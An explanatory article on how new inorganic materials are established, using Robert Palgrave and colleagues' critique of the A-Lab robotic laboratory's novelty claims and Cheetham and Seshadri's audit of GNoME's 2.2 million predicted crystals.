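# Judging claims of AI scientific discovery: lessons from Robert Palgrave's critique of A-Lab and GNoME

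## How chemists establish that a material is new

In November 2023, Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that its machine-learning system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new stable crystal structures. That month, a group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory also reported in *Nature* that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that mixes, heats and analyses inorganic powders under software control, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days.

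Robert Palgrave, a professor of chemistry at University College London, objected to the A-Lab claim soon after it appeared. He and Leslie Schoop, a materials chemist at Princeton, led the re-analysis by Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, which concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Palgrave makes inorganic solids and works out what they are. According to HarwellXPS's *Professor Robert Palgrave*, he co-directs Britain's national facility for X-ray photoelectron spectroscopy, a technique that identifies the elements at a surface and their chemical state. The Palgrave Research Group also studies how positively charged ions are arranged in complex oxide crystals, known as cation ordering, which was the subject of much of the A-Lab dispute.

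A few months earlier, Palgrave had publicly checked the claims for LK-99, a compound of copper, lead, phosphorus and oxygen that a Seoul start-up had announced as a superconductor at room temperature and normal pressure. By late August 2023, dozens of replication attempts had persuaded many specialists that it was not one, according to the University of Illinois (2023). Schoop and her collaborators tried to establish what LK-99 was. Physics World reported that the best crystal in their batch contained at least three different components, which meant that much of the debate over LK-99's properties had been about a mixture.

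### Composition, structure and order

A crystal is a solid in which one small block of atoms, the unit cell, repeats in every direction. Chemists tell inorganic crystals apart by composition (which elements, in what ratio) and by structure (how the atoms are arranged in the cell). Diamond and graphite have the same composition, pure carbon, but different structures. The standard catalogue of reported inorganic crystals, the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), has about 200,000 entries, some of them duplicates.

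Many inorganic solids, unlike molecules, have no fixed formula. Sodium chloride and potassium chloride share a structure, and potassium can replace sodium in any proportion, which gives the series Na₁₋ₓKₓCl with x anywhere between 0 and 1. As x rises, the unit cell expands smoothly and the diffraction pattern shifts slightly. If the crystals with x = 0.1 and x = 0.2 counted as different materials, a chemist could make any number of new materials just by varying the proportions. Leeman and colleagues offer no general rule for when a change in composition makes a new material, because the answer depends on the field. For example, a trace of impurity hardly alters silicon's diffraction pattern but greatly changes its conductivity. They ask anyone who claims a new material to explain how it relates to the known ones and what sets it apart.

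A material's composition and average structure don't show whether its atoms are ordered or disordered. In Na₁₋ₓKₓCl, sodium and potassium share one set of positions at random, which chemists call compositional disorder. A crystallographer records such a position as, say, half sodium and half potassium. In an ordered structure, each element occupies its own set of positions, which often makes the repeating cell larger or less symmetrical. Ordered and disordered crystals can therefore have the same formula but be different materials.

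Leeman and colleagues argue that predicting an ordered crystal does not amount to predicting the disordered one, because order changes a material's properties. In spinels, a large family of oxides, the distribution of the metals governs magnetism and electrical transport. By the same reasoning, if an ordered version of a known disordered compound is different enough to count as new, the order is the only thing new about it, and the discoverer has to demonstrate that order.

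TaCr₂O₆ shows how a known material can be mistaken for a new one. MatterGen, Microsoft's crystal-generating model, predicted it as a novel compound, but the synthesis gave a disordered form, Ta₁/₃Cr₂/₃O₂, which is the same formula divided by three (Juelsholt 2025, *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*). *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that chemists had first made a disordered form in 1971.

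Order is also a continuum, as *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (Peng and Zhong, 2026) describes it. Crystallographers measure it with an order parameter, which is 0 when elements share positions at random and, in the simplest case, 1 when order is perfect. The predicted compound YAl₃Cu₂ had an order parameter of 0.7 when Di Gianluca and colleagues made it. Nobody had reported that composition, but YAl₂Cu₃ was already known in the same type of structure, with aluminium and copper sharing some positions. The team left YAl₃Cu₂ out of its strictest count of new materials, though another group might reasonably have included it.

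### Why calculations favour ordered crystals

Predictions of new compounds start from their energies. Density functional theory (DFT) is the standard quantum-mechanical method for computing a crystal's energy, normally at absolute zero. To judge whether a compound is stable, chemists have to compare its energy with those of the alternatives, because even a well-bonded compound can break up into others that are lower in energy.

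The comparison uses the convex hull, the set of lowest-energy compounds and mixtures at each composition. For example, if the energies of two elements A and B are set to zero, the compound AB might have an energy of −100 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom. A mixture with half its atoms in pure A and half in AB would then have the overall composition A₃B and an energy of −50 meV per atom. A proposed compound A₃B at −40 meV per atom would lie 10 meV per atom above the hull and should separate into A and AB. At −60 meV per atom, it would lie on the hull, and the calculation would predict that it is stable.

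Whether a compound is calculated to be stable depends on which competing phases are included and how accurate their energies are. Di Gianluca and colleagues looked up their candidate compounds in three large databases. Of the 31 that appeared in more than one, 14 lay below the hull of the other compositions in one database and above it in another.

Lists of computed materials usually leave out disordered crystals. A standard DFT calculation needs a definite atom at every position, but in a disordered crystal two elements can share the same type of position, with either one occupying it at random. Researchers can average the two elements into a fictitious atom, which loses local detail, or compute many explicit arrangements, which takes a lot of computation. According to Leeman and colleagues, the Materials Project, the public database of computed crystal structures from which A-Lab's targets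 came, contains no compositionally disordered compounds. Di Gianluca and colleagues estimate that about half of the entries in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD) have some disorder.

The temperature of the calculation adds to the bias. At a given temperature T the stable form is the one with the lowest free energy, which is the energy minus T times the entropy (for solids at ordinary pressure, energy and enthalpy are nearly the same). Random sharing has a high entropy because the atoms can occupy the positions in so many ways. For ideal mixing the entropy per mixed site is

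S = −k Σ xᵢ ln xᵢ

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 0.0862 meV per kelvin, and xᵢ is the fraction of the shared positions that element i occupies. With two elements in equal parts (x = 0.5) the sum gives S = k ln 2, or 0.693k. A furnace at 1,000 °C is at 1,273 kelvin, where kT is about 110 meV. Disorder therefore lowers the free energy by 110 × 0.693, or about 76 meV per mixed site. With a quarter of one element and three quarters of the other the figure is 62 meV. At absolute zero it is nothing at all.

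So an ordered arrangement must be more than 76 meV per mixed site lower in energy than the random one to remain the stable form in that furnace. If the difference were 30 meV, a calculation at absolute zero would correctly rank the ordered form first, but on this estimate it would be stable only below about 230 °C, where the metal atoms in most oxides hardly move. These energies are significant by the standards of the field. The three wholly new compounds that Di Gianluca and colleagues eventually made lay between 16 and 42 meV per atom below the competing compositions in the database that supplied them.

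The 76 meV is an upper limit because, as Peng and Zhong explain, the ideal formula treats every arrangement as equally likely, whereas real atoms prefer some neighbours to others, which reduces the entropy. Still, low temperatures favour order and high temperatures favour disorder. A chemist who finds disorder in a cooled sample cannot conclude from that alone that the ordered form is impossible, since it may need a lower temperature and more time to form than anyone has tried.

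### What a powder pattern can establish

Chemists usually identify what a furnace has produced by powder X-ray diffraction (PXRD). They direct X-rays of one wavelength λ at the powder and record the intensity at each angle, which gives a pattern of peaks. Layers of atoms a distance d apart reflect strongly only at the angle θ for which λ = 2d sin θ, so each spacing in the crystal produces a peak at its own angle. The positions of the peaks depend on the size and shape of the unit cell, and their heights depend on which atoms are where inside it. A mixture produces the patterns of all its components, overlaid. An unfamiliar pattern may therefore come from a new compound or, as Dairaghi notes in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*, from two different structures mixed together.

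Ordering can add peaks to a diffraction pattern. If two elements alternate where they previously mixed at random, the crystal repeats over a longer distance, which produces peaks that the disordered crystal lacks. In some structures, ordering only changes the heights of existing peaks. The size of both effects depends on the elements, because X-rays scatter from electrons. The intensity of an added peak is roughly proportional to the square of the difference between the two elements' scattering.

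Two alloys tested by Di Gianluca and colleagues show how much this matters. In Hf₂MoIr, the elements in question are molybdenum, with 42 electrons, and iridium, with 77. The predicted order would have produced a peak at 23.6 degrees, but none appeared, even after a week at 1,000 °C, so the order was absent. In Al₈FeCo₇, the elements are iron, with 26 electrons, and cobalt, with 27. The ordering peaks would have been at most 0.04 percent as intense as the strongest peak, and ordered and disordered models fitted the data equally well, so the sample could be either.

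Two other measurements, neither part of a routine laboratory scan, can sometimes decide such a case. One uses neutrons, which scatter from nuclei, because neighbouring elements can scatter them with quite different strengths. The other uses a synchrotron, a source of intense X-rays whose wavelength can be tuned close to an energy that one of the elements absorbs. According to the International Union of Crystallography's *Rietveld refinement guidelines* (1999), this can reduce that element's scattering by the equivalent of 5 to 20 electrons, which is more than enough to distinguish iron from cobalt.

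The guidelines are named after Rietveld refinement, in which chemists adjust a structural model to fit its calculated diffraction pattern to a measured one.

1. The analyst supplies a model for each compound thought to be present: a unit cell, the atoms in it, and the fractions of any elements that share a position.
2. Software calculates the peaks, gives them a realistic width and shape, and adds a background.
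3. It adjusts the model and the peak shapes to minimise Σ wᵢ(yᵢ,observed − yᵢ,calculated)², where y is the intensity at each point and the weight w is larger for more precise points.
4. The analyst inspects the remaining differences, the estimated proportion of each compound, and summary statistics such as Rwp, a weighted percentage misfit, and χ², which is close to 1 when the misfit is no bigger than the noise.

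Bad data can make the procedure unreliable. Plate-shaped grains, for instance, tend to lie flat, which exaggerates some peaks and weakens others, and evidence that the atoms are ordered may depend on those peak heights. Even with perfect data, a good fit statistic does not prove that a structure is correct. Rwp and χ² cover the entire pattern, including the background, and a smooth background is easy to fit even when the crystal structure is wrong. A low-symmetry model has more adjustable parameters and tends to fit better for that reason alone. Different structures can also give the same powder pattern, because the measurement reduces a three-dimensional arrangement of atoms to a single line of peaks.

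Fit statistics also limit automated analysis because they don't measure how much each peak matters to the claim. Leeman and colleagues observe that the absence of one small ordering peak can refute a claim of order while barely changing the overall fit. A peak of the same size from a minor impurity may hardly matter. An analyst has to know what question the experiment was meant to answer and check the peaks that bear on it.

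### The standard of proof

Refinement improves the model the analyst supplies but does not generate alternatives. An analyst who hopes for a new compound may try only that compound, get a tolerable fit and stop. Leeman and colleagues call this positive testing, which means looking for evidence that confirms a hypothesis without seriously trying to refute it. A tolerable fit is weak evidence for a new compound because so many compounds are already known, and one of them might fit as well or better.

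To establish that a compound is new, chemists must show that it fits the data better than any known material that might realistically have formed under the same conditions. Suppose a chemist heats the elements X, Y and Z in the hope of making XYZ. The product might instead contain the known compounds XY, XZ or YZ, other combinations such as XY₂Z₄, unreacted starting materials or likely contaminants. If any of these, alone or mixed, account for the data, there is no reason to infer a new material. If the compound is claimed to be new because its atoms are ordered, chemists must also compare the data with the disordered version of the same crystal. If both versions fit equally well, chemists keep the simpler, more symmetrical model until another technique distinguishes between the two.

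This puts the burden of proof on the discoverer, and it will sometimes reject a compound that is really there. Al₈FeCo₇, for example, may well be ordered. The burden still seems rightly placed when someone claims a discovery, because a failure to prove the claim leaves the prediction open. Leeman and colleagues say repeatedly that chemists may yet make the ordered compounds by other routes.

Chemists have to measure a material's composition as well as its diffraction pattern, because the pattern may hardly change when one metal replaces another, and the recipe doesn't guarantee which elements entered the crystal. They can measure the elements directly, for example from the X-rays that a sample emits under an electron beam. But most such methods average over a large volume, so if the powder is a mixture, the average may not match any of the compounds in it. Because of this, and because mixed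 oxides are hard to separate, chemists insist on nearly pure samples.

Chemists also have to search the literature, because a compound missing from a database may still have been made before. Di Gianluca and colleagues screened their targets mainly through databases, and only a later, more thorough literature search turned up earlier reports of three compounds they had made. One of them, YSnCu, was already in the ICSD, although the Materials Project labelled it "theoretical".

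Their study is the most recent test of the strict standard. They attempted 34 predicted compounds by arc melting, in which an electric arc fuses the elements together, and found three ordered compounds that nobody had reported before: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. Ten targets produced what they classed as disordered relatives of the predicted compounds, though three of these, including Al₈FeCo₇, were doubtful. Eleven more separated into several phases. Three in 34 is a low success rate, but it may not hold for other materials, because the sample is small and mostly alloys, and rapid cooling from a melt can freeze disorder in.

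Chemists can meet this standard. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite earlier work by Gautier and colleagues, who studied only one well-understood family of three-element compounds and computed the competing phases for each system themselves. Of the 16 predicted compounds they tried to make, 15 formed with the predicted order, at compositions that no experimenter had reported.

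## A-Lab: how many new compounds did the robotic laboratory make?

Gautier and colleagues focused on a single family of compounds. Gerbrand Ceder, Yan Zeng and their group built A-Lab to test predictions from many families, using software instead of a chemist to choose each recipe and judge the product. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that A-Lab had made 41 of its 58 targets, a success rate of 71 percent.

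### From target to recipe and back

Szymanski and colleagues took their targets from compounds that the Materials Project labelled "theoretical", meaning absent from the ICSD, and that lay on the convex hull or within 10 meV per atom of it. They dropped compounds of radioactive, toxic or very rare elements, and any composition that appeared in a standard handbook or in a collection of recipes extracted by software from more than 24,000 publications. That left 432 candidates. Calculations suggested that 146 of these would be stable in air, and the team chose 58 for which it could easily get the starting powders. They conceded that their checks for novelty were not exhaustive, and they later found earlier reports of six targets. They believed that the other 52 had never been reported.

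For each target, a model trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of starting powders, on the principle that similar compounds form from similar ingredients. A second model proposed a heating temperature. Robot arms then weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and placed it in a diffractometer for an eight-minute scan.

A neural network compared the resulting pattern with simulated patterns of the target and of known compounds of the same elements. The target had no measured pattern, so the team simulated one from its computed structure, which was always ordered. A second program used Rietveld refinement to estimate how much of each compound the powder contained. If the target made up more than half of the sample, the search ended. Otherwise, another algorithm identified the intermediate compounds that had formed and proposed starting powders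 that would avoid the unhelpful ones.

CaFe₂P₂O₉ is the best example of this last step. Mixtures from the first recipes melted into glass at 1,100 °C, and at 800 °C they formed two simpler phosphates and reacted no further. Converting those phosphates to the target would have released only 8 meV per atom, too little to drive the reaction. A different pair of iron and phosphate powders formed another intermediate, CaFe₃P₃O₁₃, and converting that to the target released 77 meV per atom. At 1,000 °C this route gave a product that was 75 percent target.

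Only 130 of the 355 recipes produced their target. By the critics' count, the target made up less than half of the powder in seven of the 41 successes. The researchers obtained two more targets by reheating samples themselves, which brought the total to 43 of 58, or 74 percent. They also gave a hypothetical rate of 78 percent, or 43 of 55, which leaves out three targets whose calculated energies were probably wrong. Critics later mistook this figure for the rate after human help.

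### Palgrave's thread and the re-analysis

Palgrave posted his objections on X on 30 November 2023, the day after the paper appeared. According to Chemistry World (2024), he wrote of "very serious problems" with the analysis, and Schoop then contacted him to propose a fuller study. Ceder responded on LinkedIn in December with additional data. He accepted that a human could refine the patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* described the new data as evidence that the products contained the right ingredients. Evidence about ingredients cannot resolve the main objection, which was about how the atoms were arranged.

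Leeman and colleagues posted their critique as a preprint in January 2024, and the journal PRX Energy published it on 7 March. They did not have the raw measurements, so they recovered the diffraction patterns by digitising the published figures. Their software could not pick out the plotted data points, so they reconstructed the data by adding the fitted curve to the plotted difference between the data and the fit. They also had to estimate the peak shapes because they lacked the instrument's settings. They acknowledged that the recovered data were poorer than the originals and did not call their fits definitive. They also did not refine all 43 patterns, and for many compounds they only matched the main peaks to known materials.

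They sorted the problems into four types and counted them among 36 products that A-Lab's makers had classed as full successes:

- **Very poor fits (18 of 36).** The model missed strong peaks, so it could not establish what was in the powder. In the sample reported as Ba₂ZrSnO₆, for example, the critics could account for all the obvious peaks with two of the starting materials and two known compounds.
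- **A changed structure (8 of 36).** The structure file behind the fit was not the predicted one. Usually it was a disordered version of the target.
- **No evidence of order (24 of 36).** The prediction was an ordered version of a known disordered compound, and nothing in the data showed that the order was there.
- **Already reported (3 of 36).** The compound itself was in the literature.

Many products had more than one of these problems, and 35 of the 36 had at least one.

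Cases of the third type vary in strength. For Zn₃Ni₄(SbO₆)₂, one of the seven partial successes, the data contradict the prediction, because order should have produced a strong peak at 17.9 degrees and that peak was missing. In MgTi₂NiO₆, ordering would only slightly change the heights of existing peaks, so the scan could not show whether the compound was ordered. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the decisive peak lay at 9.3 degrees, but A-Lab's scans started at 10. The critics' case against these last two rests on A-Lab's burden to prove order, not on evidence of disorder.

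Five of the products were lead-antimony oxides with a second metal mixed in. Chemists had made disordered versions of all five by 1986. These oxides are related to Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

Leeman and colleagues accepted that three of the 58 targets, or 5 percent, had been made in the predicted form: MnAgO₂, Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂ and CaFe₂P₂O₉. They found the diffraction data convincing only for CaFe₂P₂O₉, and Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂ had formed only when the researchers intervened. None of the three was new by the time the A-Lab paper appeared. CaFe₂P₂O₉ is harder to judge, because mineralogists described it as a natural mineral, crocobelonite, in 2023, after Ceder's group had submitted its manuscript. A-Lab had therefore made a correctly predicted compound without a published example to follow.

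### Mg₃NiO₄, worked through

Mg₃NiO₄ was one of the two targets that needed human help. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide both have the structure of rock salt, in which metal and oxygen atoms alternate. The Materials Project predicted a version of Mg₃NiO₄ in which magnesium and nickel occupy separate sets of metal positions.

That order would produce an extra peak near 21.1 degrees. Leeman and colleagues point out that the measured pattern has no such peak, and the structure file accompanying the A-Lab paper shows the two metals sharing their positions at random. The sample was therefore not the predicted crystal.

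The size of the unit cell indicates what it was. When two compounds with the same structure mix, the edge of the cell usually changes in proportion to the composition, a rule known as Vegard's law. The edge is 4.214 Å in magnesium oxide and 4.1718 Å in nickel oxide (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre). If x is the fraction of magnesium among the metal atoms, then

a = 4.1718 + x(4.214 − 4.1718)

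A-Lab's file gives a = 4.2031 Å, so

x = (4.2031 − 4.1718) / (4.214 − 4.1718) = 0.0313 / 0.0422 ≈ 0.74

Mg₃NiO₄ has three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom, which is x = 0.75. The product's composition was therefore almost exactly as intended, but the material was an ordinary solid solution of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide. Chemists have studied these solid solutions for decades, and a 1992 paper covers this composition.

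The energies make the result unsurprising. Szymanski and colleagues calculated that the last step to the ordered crystal would release only 11 meV per atom. At the 1,000 °C they used, random mixing in these proportions lowers the free energy by up to 62 meV per metal site, or 31 meV per atom, since half the atoms are oxygen.

### The correction

*Nature* published a correction on 19 January 2026, more than two years after the paper. The correction changed "novel materials" in the title to "inorganic materials". In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that they had meant the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science".

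The original text only partly supports that reading. It described the targets as new to the lab, meaning they were absent from the data used to train its recipe software. But it also stated that 52 of the 58 had, to the authors' knowledge, no previous synthesis reports, and its methods section described how they had verified novelty against the literature. Those were claims that the compounds were new to science as a whole, and the correction in effect withdraws them.

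The authors also re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand, and reviewers assessed this work after publication. One success, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, had been in the training data, so the authors removed it from both the successes and the targets, leaving 40 successes among 57 targets. In four more cases, the pattern could not distinguish the target from known compounds. These four remain among the targets but no longer count as successes, so the new total is 36 of 57, or 63 percent.

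| Count | Made | Targets | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, A-Lab alone | 41 | 58 | 71% |
| Original paper, with two made after human help | 43 | 58 | 74% |
| Original paper, also leaving out three targets with suspect energies | 43 | 55 | 78% |
| Leeman and colleagues, made as predicted | 3 | 58 | 5% |
| Corrected paper, A-Lab alone | 36 | 57 | 63% |
| Corrected paper, with two made after human help | 38 | 57 | 67% |
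| Corrected paper, also leaving out three targets with suspect energies | 38 | 54 | 70% |

These 36 differ from the 36 "successes" in which the critics counted errors. The critics included the two compounds made with human help and left out the seven that made up less than half of their samples. The corrected group excludes those two compounds but still contains at least three of the seven.

In a table in the correction's new supplement, Szymanski and colleagues list the closest earlier report they could find for each target. Of the 42 compounds they had claimed at some point and did not remove (the 36, the four inconclusive ones and the two made with help), 38 have an earlier report of the same or a closely related composition. The exceptions are CaNi(PO₃)₄, KBaGdWO₆, KBaPrWO₆ and Mn₇(P₂O₇)₄.

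If A-Lab made any compound with a previously unknown composition, it is most likely one of these four, but the published evidence for them was weak. Leeman and colleagues noted that the pattern expected for CaNi(PO₃)₄ is almost identical to that of a known nickel phosphate, so without measuring the elements, nobody could tell whether calcium had entered the crystal. They considered the original fits for the other three too poor to prove anything. The re-analysis may have improved those fits, but it still relies on powder diffraction.

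### Where the two sides still disagree

Much of the remaining gap between 36 and 3 comes from definitions. The corrected paper, now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), counts a synthesis as successful if it yields "either an ordered or partially disordered version" of the target. The original methods section already allowed the researchers to swap in a disordered structure when the ordered one fitted badly, and to count the result as a success. The correction moved this rule into the main text. The researchers defend it on the ground that databases of calculated crystals contain only ordered structures.

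The rule is reasonable for testing whether a robot can make a material with a given composition and framework, but it cannot support a claim of discovery when the disordered version is already known.

The definition also explains an apparent contradiction about the data. The A-Lab authors state that each of the 36 patterns can be fitted satisfactorily only if the target is included, while the critics fitted many of the same patterns with known materials alone. Often both can be right, because the critics count the target itself as a known material. For the sample reported as Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, Leeman and colleagues used a disordered lead-tin-antimony oxide from the ICSD, plus some tin oxide. The corrected supplement cites the same ICSD entry as the earlier report of that target. Both sides also cite the same entries for MgTi₂NiO₆ and Ba₂ZrSnO₆.

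Some disagreements are about what was in the powder. The critics explained the pattern of K₂TiCr(PO₄)₃ as a known potassium-titanium phosphate mixed with chromium oxide, in which case the chromium never entered the phosphate and the target did not form. X-rays barely distinguish titanium from chromium, so measuring the elements in single grains would be a better test. Even if A-Lab did make the compound, it was not new, because the A-Lab paper's own table cites a 2002 report of it.

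On questions like this one, the manual re-analysis deserves more weight than the critics' fits to digitised figures, because it used the original data and outside reviewers checked it. Leeman and colleagues, writing two years before the re-analysis, were criticising the earlier fits. The correction does not overturn the critics' main conclusion about novelty.

### What the software missed

Palgrave compared the automated refinements to the work of a complete novice, and the program's training helps explain why. According to Szymanski and colleagues, the team rewarded the program for reducing Rwp, the overall misfit, and penalized it for crashing or taking too many steps. The team trained it on eight patterns, all from samples of one compound, Li₂MnO₃, and then tested it on three mixtures of two simple powders. The training did not reward comparing an ordered model with its disordered relative,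 or give special importance to a small peak on which the claim depended.

The experts made that comparison. They knew which metals tend to share positions, looked for the peaks that an ordered structure would produce and recognised the known families the products belonged to. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who was not involved in either study, told Chemistry World that many of the patterns from supposedly different products were identical, because A-Lab had made several variants of the same material. She still thought the approach deserved publication in a leading journal. *Nature*'s reviewers also had expertise, but they accepted the paper with its claim of novelty intact. Palgrave and Schoop's group checked the compounds one at a time against the literature, which takes far longer than an ordinary review.

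The screening for novelty had a similar weakness. It removed targets whose compositions matched an earlier report, but chemists usually write the formula of a disordered compound with fractional subscripts, such as Ni₀.₂₅Mg₀.₇₅O for the compound listed in the Materials Project as Mg₃NiO₄. A search that does not convert one formula into the other will probably miss the match.

Automated analysis had not closed this gap by early 2026. In a passage added to the corrected paper, Szymanski and colleagues say that the software is generally reliable in identifying the main component of a powder but may not resolve mixtures conclusively. When they checked its 40 reported successes by hand, they judged 36 to be correct. That is a respectable rate for guiding a search, where a mistake means another furnace run. But they accepted disordered products and impure samples, so the result does not measure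 how well the software can recognise a new material.

The A-Lab team recommends that future autonomous laboratories use algorithms that handle impurities better, as well as electron microscopy and mass spectrometry. Leeman and colleagues suggest replacing powder diffraction with measurements on single crystals, which determine a structure much less ambiguously. The robots would then have to grow a crystal of each product, which is harder than making a powder.

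## GNoME: 2.2 million predicted crystals and how they were announced

A-Lab's team took its targets from the Materials Project, but also checked their stability against calculations from GNoME, which Google DeepMind announced on the same day as A-Lab. While A-Lab had 58 predictions to test, GNoME had produced 2.2 million, far more than anyone could try to make in a lab, so critics have had to judge them mostly without experiments.

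### How GNoME searches

Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, describe a cycle that they ran six times, starting from 2021 copies of the Materials Project and a similar database:

1. Software generates candidates, more than a billion in all, by substituting elements in known crystals. It can replace every atom of an element or only some of them. Replacing half the B atoms in A₂B₂O₆ with another metal, B′, gives A₂BB′O₆.
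2. A neural network estimates each candidate's energy. It treats the crystal as a graph, in which the atoms are points and lines join any two atoms less than 4 Å apart, and it passes information along the lines before producing a number. Ten networks make separate estimates, and the spread between them indicates how uncertain the result is.
3. DFT calculates the energies of the candidates that look stable or nearly so.
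4. The results join the training data, and the stable crystals become starting points for new substitutions.

A parallel method starts from chemical formulas alone. For each promising formula, software generates 100 random arrangements of the atoms, and DFT calculations then adjust the atoms' positions in each one to lower its energy.

In the first round, DFT confirmed fewer than 6 percent of the structures that the network predicted would be stable. By the last round, it confirmed more than 80 percent, compared with 33 percent on the formula route. These rates measure how well the network predicts DFT results, not how often a chemist could make the crystals.

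Merchant and colleagues traced 61 percent of their final list to partial substitutions. A partial substitution replaces some of one element's atoms in a crystal with atoms of a second element, always in a fixed arrangement. If the two elements are similar, they will often mix at random in a furnace. The search was therefore likely to produce many ordered versions of crystals that are disordered in practice.

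### What the headline numbers count

The 2.2 million are structures whose calculated energies lay below the convex hull of the earlier databases. When the team recalculated the hull with all of them included, only 381,000 remained on it, because more stable structures displaced the other 1.8 million. By the paper's own measure, most of the 2.2 million are therefore not stable. In August 2024, Google DeepMind expanded the list of 381,000 to more than 520,000 by adding crystals up to 1 meV per atom above the hull.

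Even the 381,000 are provisional, because later searches could push some of them off the hull, as GNoME did to at least 5,000 materials previously thought stable. When Merchant and colleagues repeated the calculations with a more accurate version of DFT, 84 percent of the two- and three-element crystals stayed stable.

Of the predictions, 736 matched structures in the ICSD that experimenters had made and reported without GNoME's help. These matches are 0.2 percent of the list, but that is not a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the others. The matches also don't show that the others would form. Chemists mostly report the compounds they succeed in making, so comparing predictions with their reports will rarely reveal a failed one.

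### Cheetham and Seshadri's audit

The main audit of GNoME is *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), by Cheetham and Seshadri, two materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They checked the first 250 of the 2,047 entries in GNoME Explorer, a selection on the Materials Project's website, for obvious faults. They also compiled statistics on all 384,870 entries then in the stable list, drew ten of those entries at random, and searched the ICSD for related compounds.

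Cheetham and Seshadri found some strange chemistry in the 250 entries they read, but their reading can't show how common such faults are. TbSmF₃₀, for example, contains far more fluorine than its metals can bind, and much of it sits in the crystal as F₂ molecules. They suspect that such entries arise because DFT handles gases poorly.

The statistics on the whole list are firmer. In it, 18,138 entries (4.7 percent) contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements that exist only in minute quantities. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium. Another 23,529 entries contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium, which brings the total to 10.8 percent. A filter on the elements would easily fix this fault, and A-Lab's makers applied one when they chose their targets.

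The symmetry of the crystals is a deeper problem. Crystallographers sort crystals into 230 space groups by symmetry. The two most common groups in the ICSD, which both have a centre of symmetry, cover about 16 percent of its structures but about 2 percent of GNoME's list. The four most common groups in GNoME's list, which together make up 35 percent of its entries, all lack a centre of symmetry, whereas only one of the 24 most common groups in the ICSD lacks one.

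Cheetham and Seshadri attribute the excess of low-symmetry crystals to artificial ordering. In TbSmSeO₂, GNoME puts terbium and samarium on separate positions, although the two have the same charge and nearly the same size and would almost certainly mix. Mixing would give the crystal the more symmetrical structure of a known compound, La₂SeO₂. Part of the excess may instead arise because GNoME's list has a larger share of compounds with four or more elements, and crystals with many elements tend to be less symmetrical even when their ordering is real.

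All ten randomly chosen entries had a structural analogue in the ICSD, usually a more symmetrical one. In Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁, for example, hafnium and zirconium are nearly interchangeable, and niobium would probably mix with them. If all 16 of these atoms count as one metal M, the formula becomes M₁₆Ir₈N₄, which simplifies to M₄Ir₂N. Chemists reported a compound with this formula, Zr₄Ir₂N, in 1967.

Analogues are different compounds with the same structure, such as sodium chloride and potassium chloride. One of the ten entries, Ac₄P₈S₂₈Tl₈, has the structure of a known compound, with actinium and thallium in place of lanthanum and rubidium. In the A-Lab dispute, by contrast, the critics often found an earlier report of the same elements in the same proportions, which is a much stronger objection.

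Ten entries are also a small sample. If a fraction p of the list has an analogue, the chance that all ten sampled entries have one is p¹⁰. For p = 0.69 that chance is about 2.5 percent, so the 95 percent confidence interval extends down to about 69 percent. The result is compatible with nearly 120,000 entries having no analogue.

The sample therefore can't show how many new types of structure GNoME found. Merchant and colleagues counted 45,500 new prototypes, meaning arrangements of atoms regardless of the elements that fill them. Cheetham and Seshadri expect few truly new ones. Artificial ordering may explain part of the gap, because software that compares ordered structures can mistake an ordered variant of a known crystal for a new prototype. But if each prototype appeared only once, together they would make up 12 percent of the list, and a random sample of ten would contain none of them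 more than a quarter of the time.

### How much of the list would be disordered?

Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, estimated this for the whole database. They used 118,684 ICSD entries to train and test a neural network that predicts whether two or more elements will share a position from the formula alone. It was right for 90 percent of the entries held back for testing, compared with 65 percent if every crystal were labelled "ordered".

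The network classified 80 to 84 percent of GNoME's expanded list as disordered, depending on the confidence threshold. For compositions in the Materials Project that had no match in the ICSD, the figure was 39 to 47 percent. Jakob and colleagues say the GNoME estimate has considerable uncertainty because GNoME's compositions are unlike those in the network's training data.

Some checks support it. The network classed nine of Cheetham and Seshadri's ten random entries as disordered. Di Gianluca and colleagues provide a better test because they had real samples from trying to make 34 predicted compounds from other databases. The network rated 14 of those targets as more likely than not to be disordered. None of the 14 formed as predicted, and the team classed nine of the products as disordered relatives of the targets.

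Even the higher estimate leaves about 90,000 ordered crystals, nearly twice the 48,000 stable ones in the earlier databases. Chemists could make at most that many as predicted, since some would separate into other compounds instead.

### What a long list is good for

Cheetham and Seshadri propose that an important prediction should be novel, credible and useful. They call a prediction novel if it is more than a trivial extension of known compounds, and credible if someone could make the compound. They reserve the word "material" for compounds with some demonstrated use, so they don't count GNoME's proposed compounds as new materials.

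Usefulness is a poor test of discovery. In 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, Schoop says that chemists know the properties of only a fraction of some 50,000 known inorganic compounds. Many compounds that undoubtedly exist would therefore fail the test. Cheetham and Seshadri themselves say that most breakthroughs have come from exploring compounds that were already known. Their point about usefulness does count against DeepMind's announcement, which credited GNoME with multiplying the number of "technologically viable materials".

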